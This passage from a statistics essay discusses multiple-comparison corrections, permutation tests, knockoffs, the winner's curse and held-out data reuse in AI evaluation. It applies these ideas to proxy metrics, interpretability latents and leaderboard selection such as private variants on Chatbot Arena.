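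One of the three scores measures whether an assistant can still add something useful once the user considers the task finished. Three of its six correlations with existing benchmarks were significant before correction, and none were after Holm. The designers present this as statistical support for their claim that the score measures something the benchmarks don't. But by their test, the three correlations that lost significance must be moderate, between about 0.50 and 0.65, and a correlation that fails a strict correction on 16 models may still be real.

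### Shuffling the target

Bonferroni treats 80 near-identical metrics as 80 separate chances of a false match. The permutation test of the maximum, which Westfall and Young described in 1993, measures the overlap instead:

1. Shuffle the benchmark scores among the 18 models.
2. Correlate all 80 metrics with the shuffled scores and record only the highest correlation.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Use the value that the recorded maximum exceeded in 5% of the shuffles as the threshold.

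Shuffling leaves the overlaps among the metrics intact, so the threshold adjusts to them. If the 80 metrics behave like 20 independent ones, the threshold is about 0.63 instead of 0.70, and metrics C and D pass. The test controls the family-wise error rate however the metrics overlap. It assumes that, if no metric is related to the target, every assignment of scores to models is equally likely. Trends and model families break this assumption.

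The shuffled search must include every step of the real one. For a combination of three metrics, each shuffle must repeat the search over all 82,160 triplets and their weights. Fan and colleagues' bootstrap follows the same principle.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares corrections in simulated AI evaluations. With yes-or-no scores and only 15 observations, Bonferroni gave a false alarm in 0.2% of cases, far below the 5% it allows, while a maximum-statistic method gave one in 3.0%. But averaged over all sample sizes, Bonferroni found the best alternative in 21.0% of cases, the maximum-statistic method in 21.9%, and Benjamini–Hochberg in 26.0%. More data would help such evaluations far more than a better correction would.

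### How genetics settled on one number

In a genome-wide association study, geneticists compare people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of markers, places where DNA commonly varies. People usually inherit neighbouring markers together, so the tests overlap heavily. By convention, an association counts as significant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains that Risch and Merikangas proposed this threshold, which is 0.05 divided by a million independent tests.

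Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace the original figure of a million tests to an imagined study of 100,000 genes, with five markers in each and a test for either variant of each marker. The figure had little to do with how DNA overlaps. They call its assumptions obsolete, but better methods gave similar answers. One group ran permutation tests on ten stretches of the genome and found the equivalent of 150 independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA, which gives a threshold of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ when scaled up to the whole genome.

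Dudbridge and Gusnanto used the DNA of about 3,000 people from the general population. They labelled a random half of them "cases", tested 359,491 markers, kept the smallest p-values and repeated this 10,000 times. The markers behaved like 227,838 independent tests. They estimated that testing every marker in the genome would be equivalent to 693,138 independent tests, which gives a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. A shortcut based on principal components gave only 33,279 tests for the 359,491 markers, and a threshold based on that number would have let through far too many false matches.

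They counted the whole genome, not just the markers tested, because a p-value alone doesn't show how likely a match is to be real. That also depends on how plausible it was beforehand:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a real match passes) / (chance that an unrelated one passes)

Suppose one candidate metric in 100 is really related to the target, and a test at the 0.05 level detects 80% of real relations. An evaluator who tests a single metric picked at random needs no multiple-comparison correction. But if the result is significant, the odds that the relation is real are 1/99 × 0.80/0.05 = 0.16, a probability of about 14%. A metric chosen for a good reason has much better odds before the test.

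Geneticists still adjust the number of tests they correct for when their data differ. Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues (2008), in *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, proposed counting one test for each block of linked markers and one for each marker outside the blocks. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* used a related method to reduce 7,519,176 variants to 431,896 independent tests, and set a p-value threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

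AI researchers could agree on a threshold in this way for a widely used sparse autoencoder, because its latents, like the genome, form a fixed list. Proxy metrics have no fixed list, because any team can invent more of them. A shared threshold would also be hard to meet with few models. With 18 models, for example, a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸ requires a correlation of about 0.92.

### Does the best candidate beat the current metric?

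The tests so far check only whether a metric is related to the target. A developer who already uses a metric, such as ordinary loss, needs to know whether the best new one predicts the target better. A new metric could pass all of these tests and still predict no better than loss.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, designed a test for this case. His examples are economic forecasts and trading rules, with one observation per period. For each candidate k and each observation, the analyst calculates how much smaller the candidate's prediction error is than that of the current method, and averages this advantage over the n observations to get f̄ₖ. The test statistic is the largest advantage:

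V = max over k of √n f̄ₖ

To find out how large V could become by luck, the analyst draws a new sample of n observations from the data, with replacement, and recalculates every average as f̄ₖ*. The advantage expected by luck is then

V* = max over k of √n (f̄ₖ* − f̄ₖ)

Subtracting f̄ₖ removes each candidate's measured advantage and leaves only the random variation around it. The p-value is the share of resamples in which V* exceeds V. The test resamples all candidates together, so it allows for their overlap. For time series, White draws blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves the dependence between neighbours.

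The subtraction treats every candidate as exactly as good as the current method, even those that are clearly worse. Adding many poor and erratic candidates can therefore make it harder for a good one to reach significance. The theory also assumes a large number of observations and a series whose behaviour doesn't change over time. With 18 models, the result would be only a rough guide.

To apply the test to proxy metrics, an evaluator could use each metric in turn to predict each model's benchmark accuracy from data on the other models, then compare the errors with those of predictions based on loss. The evaluator needs the predictions from every metric tried. White notes that accounting for other people's searches would also require their results, so teams should record and publish the scores of the candidates they reject.

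### What the thresholds require of 18 models and of 4,096 sentences

With few models, any valid correction misses many real correlations. When 80 candidates are tested across 18 models, Bonferroni requires a correlation of about 0.70, and a metric whose true correlation is 0.6 would pass only about one time in four. With 51 independent models, the threshold falls to 0.44, and the same metric would pass more than nine times in ten.

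Tests that use only the order of the models also can't produce very small p-values when there are few models. In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, nine misaligned and nine aligned labels can be assigned to the 18 models in 48,620 ways, so no latent's permutation p-value can fall below 1/48,620, or about 0.00002. Bonferroni for 2.1 million latents requires 0.000000024, which is more than 800 times smaller, so even a latent that separated the groups perfectly would fail. Such a latent could pass only if each group had at least 15 independent models.

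The permutation test of the maximum avoids this problem because it also uses the size of the difference. For each of the 48,620 labellings, the researcher computes the difference between the two groups on every latent, in standard deviations, and records the largest. If latent #10 separates the real groups by more than any latent does under the other labellings, the p-value for the whole screen is 1/48,620.

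That p-value assumes the 18 models were interchangeable, but they were not. Each subject had one model trained on bad answers and one trained on good ones, so it is safer to swap labels only within these pairs. Nine pairs allow 2⁹ = 512 labellings and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.002, which is still low enough. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/16, or about 0.06, so no result could reach the 5% level.

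Screens over text have the opposite problem, because very weak correlations can pass. With 32,768 latents and 4,096 sentences, the Bonferroni threshold is a correlation of only about 0.075 in either direction, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the target. Suppose long film reviews tend to be more negative, and sentence length correlates at 0.3 with both the sentiment label and a latent that tracks only length. That latent will correlate with sentiment at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and pass.

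*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes failing to correct for multiple comparisons, which is an error of estimation, from measuring something other than what the claim is about. Statisticians already have remedies for the first problem. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls on them to develop multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons, which suggests that such corrections are not yet routine in that work.

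### Knockoffs

Knockoffs address one kind of confounding, in which a candidate matches the target only because it overlaps with another candidate. Candès and colleagues call a candidate null if it adds no information about the target once the other candidates are known. A latent that is active whenever the real sentiment latent is active would pass a correlation test but is null by this definition.

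The method gives every candidate a fake partner, its knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the originals have, and each has the same correlation with the other originals as its partner does. The analyst constructs them without looking at the target, so they can't add any information about it. The method then has three steps:

1. Fit one model that predicts the target from all the candidates and all the knockoffs.
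2. For each candidate, subtract the knockoff's importance in the model from the candidate's own. Call the result W.
3. Choose the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of candidates with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is no more than q, and accept the candidates with W ≥ t.

A null candidate beats its knockoff only by chance, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) presented the earlier version of the method, designed for linear models. The newer version allows any relation between candidates and target, and more candidates than observations. When Candès and colleagues applied it to genetic data on Crohn's disease, they made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

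In exchange, the analyst must know the joint distribution of the candidates, because the knockoffs have to reproduce it. Barber, Candès and Samworth proved in *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) that if the analyst only estimates this distribution, the FDR can rise in proportion to the errors in the estimate. The method suits cases with plenty of unlabelled data, which language models can easily supply. Eighteen models are far too few to learn how 80 metrics vary together, so the method doesn't suit that case.

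Knockoffs are also no use for picking one winner. Even if no candidate has a large negative W, the ratio in step 3 is still 1 divided by the number accepted, so for q = 0.1 the method must accept at least ten candidates or none.

### Are three quarters of active latents noise?

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to SAE latents from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, to find which ones relate to whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Of the 32,768 latents at one layer, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. With the FDR set at 0.1, the method selected 129 of these. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents examined carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

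The 129 latents are a better shortlist than a ranking by correlation would give, but the claim about the other 383 doesn't follow, because the method limits only false discoveries and not missed ones. It can easily miss a latent that is weakly related to sentiment. It can also miss both of two latents that carry the same information, since neither adds much to the other.

The study's counts are weak evidence that it missed some relevant latents. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. If null latents split evenly between these groups, at most about 360 of the 512 are null, so at least 152 carry information, with a standard error of about 19. The study selected 129 latents, of which up to a tenth are expected to be false, so about 116 should be real. The gap between 152 and 116 is less than two standard errors. The count also can't reveal latents whose relation to sentiment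 is so weak that their W is negative almost half the time.

Choosing the 512 latents by activation didn't use the sentiment labels, so it doesn't bias the selection. But the 25% describes only the most active 1.6% of the latents, not the whole dictionary. The latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5% of the sentences, which suggests that a filter favouring frequently active latents may have removed other useful ones.

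A bigger concern is that Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the latents. SAE latents are zero on most inputs and never negative, so normal knockoffs, which are often negative and almost never exactly zero, imitate them poorly. The even split of null latents is then no longer guaranteed. Enkhbayar describes the guarantee as needing no assumption of normality, which is true of the general method but not of knockoffs made this way.

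*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) shows that the problem can be serious. Normal knockoffs failed to keep the FDR at 10% in two of its simulations. In one, each observation had 30 randomly chosen variables out of 100 that shared the same value, while the rest were zero, which crudely resembles latents that switch on together. In the other, the variables often took extreme values. Normal knockoffs worked in three other simulations, including one modelled on genetic data, so a poor imitation doesn't always cause harm.

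*Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) proves that normal knockoffs can still control the FDR under certain conditions. For variables with frequent extreme values, one condition is that the number of candidates must be much smaller than the square root of the number of observations. With 4,096 sentences, the square root is 64, so 512 latents are too many to meet this condition.

Enkhbayar could check the procedure with a method from *Deep Knockoffs*. This would mean keeping the real latents, simulating a target that depends on only a few of them, chosen in advance, then running the whole selection and counting the false discoveries. Repeating this many times would show whether the FDR stays below 10% for data like this.

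Redundant latents can also make the method miss real associations. In Enkhbayar's version, the combination of latents that varies least limits how much every knockoff can differ from its original. A single group of near-copies can therefore make all the knockoffs closely resemble their originals, which leaves little difference for W to measure.

Other figures in the study are weaker support than they look. The average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, but the latents were selected for having the largest values, and the same selection from pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative values of W as signs of actively misleading latents, although under this method null latents are expected to produce such values by chance. The claim that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives" is also too strong,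 because the 10% limit applies to the average share of false positives over many repetitions, not to the share in this one list.

The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the same sentences used to train it. The study reports this figure in one place for the selected latents and in another for all 512 latents and their knockoffs. If the classifier used all of them, it had 1,024 inputs, and an unrestricted linear fit with that many inputs would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 training sentences even if their labels were random. Enkhbayar's classifier had a penalty on its weights, which lowers this 72% figure, but measuring how much the latents reveal about sentiment would still require testing the classifier on new sentences.

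### Trends, families and the choice of method

Shuffling is only valid if it preserves the dependence between nearby points in the data. Shuffling single weeks or checkpoints destroys the drift in the target, so the shuffled targets are harder to match than the real one and the threshold comes out too low. A block permutation moves whole stretches instead. If neighbouring checkpoints correlate at 0.95, those 40 steps apart correlate at only 0.13, so blocks of 40 would preserve most of the dependence. But 200 checkpoints contain only five such blocks, which can be ordered in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120.

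Blocks don't help with a random walk or a steady rise, because the dependence extends over the whole series. The analyst can instead simulate targets that drift like the real one and run the full screen on each, as Richman and Roberts did with Google Correlate.

For related models, the equivalent is to shuffle whole families, keeping the scores within each family together. Only families of the same size can be swapped. The 18 models of Patel and colleagues came in families of nine, three, two, two, one and one, which allow four arrangements, so no p-value could be lower than 1/4. Averaging each family into one observation would allow 720 arrangements, but with six observations, a correlation would have to reach 0.97 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 80 metrics. Shuffling scores within families is possible, but it tests only whether a metric ranks models correctly within a family. A team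 planning a screen would do better to collect the same number of models from each of many families.

| Choice or difficulty | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | Permutation test of the maximum, or Bonferroni or Holm if shuffling is impractical | For shuffling, models that are interchangeable if no metric is related to the target |
| Replacing the current metric | White's Reality Check | Many observations and the results of every candidate tried |
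| Shortlist for further tests | Benjamini–Hochberg, with q of 10% or more if the later tests are cheap | Independent or positively dependent candidates |
| Overlapping candidates | Permutation test of the maximum for one winner; knockoffs for a list of candidates that each add something | For knockoffs, a good model of how the candidates vary together |
| A few models, millions of latents | Permutation test of the maximum difference | At least five matched pairs of models |
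| Trending series | Block permutation, or simulated targets if the trend spans the whole series | Several blocks longer than the dependence, or a realistic simulation |
| Model families | Permutation of whole families | Many families of equal size |

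## How should the winning candidate be checked and its score reported?

A metric or probe can pass every multiple-comparison correction and still have too high a score. The top score in a screen is usually inflated because the winner tends to be both good and lucky, and the luck won't recur on new data. An evaluator can estimate how much of the score is luck, but scoring the winner again on data not used to choose it is safer.

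### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. A simple model explains it:

measured score = true score + noise

Let τ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a candidate's true score keeps only part of its lead over the average candidate:

estimated advantage = measured advantage × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

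The fraction is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between the candidates. If all the candidates are equally good, τ is zero and the winner's lead is due entirely to chance.

For probes scored on 150 responses, the noise σ in the AUC is about 0.048. If the true AUCs have a standard deviation τ of 0.05, the fraction is 0.52, and a probe that scores 0.11 above the average is probably only about 0.06 better than average. The evaluator can estimate τ from the screen itself, because the variance of the measured scores is τ² + σ². If the measured AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.069, τ is √(0.069² − 0.048²), or about 0.05.

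The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the size of the winner's lead. The best of 57 independent probes of this kind would typically score 0.16 above the average and actually be 0.08 better. The best of 2,000 would typically score 0.23 above the average and actually be 0.12 better. The wider search finds a better probe, but that probe's score overstates its quality by more.

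Shrinking the scores can change which candidate should win if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a second probe scores only 0.09 above the average, but was tested on enough responses to cut the noise to 0.02. After shrinking, its estimated advantage is 0.08, so it is the better choice.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. A manager who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. In a simulated choice between three equally good options, the winner's estimate was too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. A *Correction* (2007) reported that an error in the simulation had made the effect look too small for unequal options. Even when the manager picks the best option 92% of the time, because the true values are two standard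 deviations apart, the chosen option is still overestimated by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, not 0.05 as first published.

The usual remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values along with the values themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that two papers arrived at this approach within a year of each other. The shrinkage formula, the simplest form of this analysis, works badly if most candidates are useless and one is excellent, because it pulls the excellent one's estimate too far towards the rest. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), written for online experiments, deals with this by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

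Shrinkage corrects only for noise. If a confounder makes a metric look good, the formula counts the confounder's effect as part of the true score.

### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One held-out split | Luck in the selection | Noise in the new score, and anything both parts of the data share |
| Nested cross-validation | Luck in the selection, with less waste of data | Anything the whole data set shares |
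| New models or new kinds of task | Matches that hold only in the original sample | Confounders present in the new cases too |
| Intervention | Candidates that only accompany the cause | Whether the effect holds in other models or at other strengths |

With a held-out split, the evaluator chooses the winner on one part of the data and scores it once on the rest. The new score is right on average, regardless of the number of candidates, because the held-out data didn't influence the choice. Splitting 3,000 responses loses little precision. But with 18 models, an even split leaves nine for the test, too few to distinguish a moderately good metric from a useless one.

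Cross-validation uses scarce data better, because each model is left out for testing in turn. Nested cross-validation repeats the whole selection in each round, so the models left out don't affect which candidate wins that round.

Skipping that repetition can make an unrelated metric look predictive. Suppose an evaluator has 80 metrics, all unrelated to benchmark accuracy, and picks the best one across all 18 models. Its correlation with accuracy is typically 0.55. The evaluator then leaves out one model at a time, fits a straight line to the other 17, and predicts the accuracy of the model left out. The squared error is about a fifth lower than guessing the average of those 17 would give. This test is misleading because each left-out model had already helped to choose the metric. If the evaluator instead picks the best of the 80 metrics again in every round, using only the other 17 models,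 the predictions are on average worse than guessing the average.

Nested cross-validation scores the selection procedure rather than one particular winner, because each round may pick a different candidate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that developers who tune prompts on a benchmark should report this score. The winner's score shows which prompt did best on the benchmark's questions, but not how well a prompt tuned the same way will do on new ones.

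The SIREN method starts after tuning is over. It freezes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two. In each split, one part sets a weight for every prompt and the other part scores them. The confidence interval allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores. In experiments with 11 open models, reporting results this way could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

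In those experiments, though, the weights were almost equal. A prompt with an accuracy of 0.80 got only about 11% more weight than one with 0.70, so the result was close to the average of the shortlist. A developer who will use only the best prompt needs much more unequal weights. The method's guarantees don't cover picking the top scorer unless further conditions hold.

Random splits, nested or not, divide one sample, so both parts contain the same model families and the same kinds of task. Holding out whole model families or kinds of deception is a much harder test, as the probes' lower scores on trained lies showed. A good result is stronger evidence when the new cases differ more from the old ones. A bad result doesn't prove that the original match was due to chance, since a real relation may hold only for the original kind of case.

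An intervention, such as steering with a latent, gives stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher, not some third factor, changes the candidate. A developer can't set a proxy metric directly, but can change only the training text and check that the metric and the benchmark move together, as in DataDecide. The intervention with the strongest effect out of many tried also needs a test on new prompts or models.

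### How held-out data wear out

Held-out data protect an evaluator only until the evaluator acts on the result. An evaluator who adjusts a probe after it fails the test, then tests it again, has started to select on the held-out data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. Their analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in magnitude (one standard deviation) in each. A classifier combining the best 500 attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

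About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the check on the held-out set by chance. They correlate with the held-out labels at only about 0.015 on average, but each correlation is in the direction the classifier uses, so together they are enough to produce 63% accuracy. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validating the attributes wouldn't have helped, because the final classifier would still have been scored on the same data.

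Testing more candidates can add much more error if the evaluator uses earlier scores to choose later candidates. If the candidates are fixed in advance, going from 100 to 10,000 of them raises the largest likely error by less than half. If each new candidate can build on earlier scores, the error can grow with the square root of the number of candidates, so the same increase can make it ten times as large. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives this square-root rate for the public rankings on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions.

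Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which limits what the analyst learns from each test. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. It stops returning scores after a set number of these larger differences. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% and still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes really were related to the label.

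The simulation used a threshold of 0.04, which was lower than the mathematical guarantee requires. With 150 responses, ordinary noise in an AUC exceeds 0.04, so the method suits test sets with thousands of examples, not small ones.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for competitions, publishes a new score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can see only about 100 new scores, however many submissions they make. The protection weakens if one participant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

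How much this matters in practice is less clear. Blum and Hardt showed that a deliberate attack could badly distort a Kaggle-style ranking but hardly affected the Ladder. In real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, they found little overfitting, and the two methods' rankings didn't differ significantly. Most participants are presumably trying to build a good classifier, not to extract the labels. But this was one competition, and a validation set of 150 responses will become unreliable after far fewer uses than a large test set.

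### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies can also test several models and keep the one with the luckiest score. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena), users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published a score only for the one they released. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

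They also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The two sides disagree about how much a company gains by picking the best score among many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this and give the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains much of the difference. The larger figures come from variants that differ in quality, and finding the best of those is a legitimate use of a benchmark. LMArena simulated identical models, so its whole gain is luck. In the shrinkage formula, this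 means the larger figures include τ, while LMArena's includes only σ.

LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable, since the margins of error were about ±21, but a company can still exploit noise of that size by entering many copies and keeping the best score. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would typically score about 21 points too high. Four times as many votes would halve that error. An error of 21 points could move a model by several places, because leading models score close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won only 58% of its contests against the 20th, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

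LMArena's main defence is that votes keep coming in after a model's release, and these fresh votes have no selection bias. They work like held-out data, but if the earlier votes stay in the average, an equal number of fresh ones only halves the excess from selection. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several variants privately. The site marks the released model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes.

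Fresh votes don't reveal how the rejected variants did. The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena for ignoring this in its first reply, because the hidden scores would show how reliably a company builds good models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting how many a company may test at once, to three for example.

Hays and colleagues show that publishing every score wouldn't remove the incentive to submit copies. If a company cares only about its highest-ranked model, each public copy gives it another chance at a lucky high score. They propose that companies rank their own models. When the votes contradict a company's ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores, so a lucky copy can't raise the company's best result. The rule also makes the leaderboard more accurate if companies rank their models correctly.

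Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was not significant even assuming no hidden variants, so hidden selection matters only for the few leads that are significant before accounting for it.

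The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors. By the Bonferroni correction, the lead would remain significant with up to 11 hidden variants. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail together, which raises the limit to between 13 and 17 at the levels of similarity Yang and Chen consider most relevant. Also allowing for errors in the other estimates lowers the limit to eight in one of their main scenarios. Nobody knows how many variants that model's developer tested.

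The similarity between variants is easy to overestimate. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the answers to individual questions correlated at 0.90 between variants, but the noise in the overall scores correlated at only 0.46. The overall score was the average of two benchmarks, and the smaller one, with 1,319 maths questions, produced 91% of its noise. The variants agreed much less on those questions than on the 14,042 in the other benchmark. The effective number of variants therefore has to be estimated from the score used to rank them.

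### Choosing by theory or by open search

An evaluator can limit the winner's curse by deciding beforehand which candidates there is good reason to expect to work. Shortening the list lowers the highest score expected by chance, but only slowly. The greater benefit is that candidates chosen for a good reason are better on average, and the evaluator should shrink each score towards the average of its own group. Suppose probes based on a theory of deception have an average AUC of 0.65 and probes with arbitrary settings average 0.55. If one of each scores 0.75, with τ and σ as before, the best estimates are 0.70 for the theory-based probe and 0.65 for the other.

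Filtering candidates by theory can also exclude the best one. Filtering by subject seems to have improved Google's mortgage forecasts, but only an unfiltered search can find signals nobody expected, such as "dresses plus size" for obesity.

Evaluators have to write down why they believe in a candidate before they test it, because people can explain almost any match once they have seen it. With plenty of data, they can search freely on one part, record the finalists and their reasons for choosing them, and test them on the rest. With 18 models there isn't enough data to both search and test, so it is better to test a short list chosen by theory.

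### What to disclose

Richman and Roberts, in *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data*, ask researchers who use search data to justify their choice of terms by theory, disclose the terms they discarded, and test predictions on new data. The same applies to AI metrics, probes and latents. A report on a winning candidate should state:

- how many candidates the team tried, including abandoned ones and every combination of settings
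- what counts as one observation, how many there were, and which of them are related, such as models from one family
- the rule that picked the winner, and whether the team fixed it before seeing any scores
- the winner's score on held-out data, with a confidence interval and the number of times the team had used those data before

A team might report that it compared 57 probes on 150 responses from three datasets, picked the one with the highest mean AUC, and scored it once on 2,000 responses from two new datasets. If the team also publishes the scores of the other 56 probes, readers can estimate τ and shrink the winner's score themselves.

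Readers still have to trust the reported number of candidates. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for that number and a record of how they fixed the list before getting any benchmark feedback. The record matters because Yang and Chen's calculation assumes a fixed list, and it no longer holds if a developer used the benchmark's scores to create new variants.
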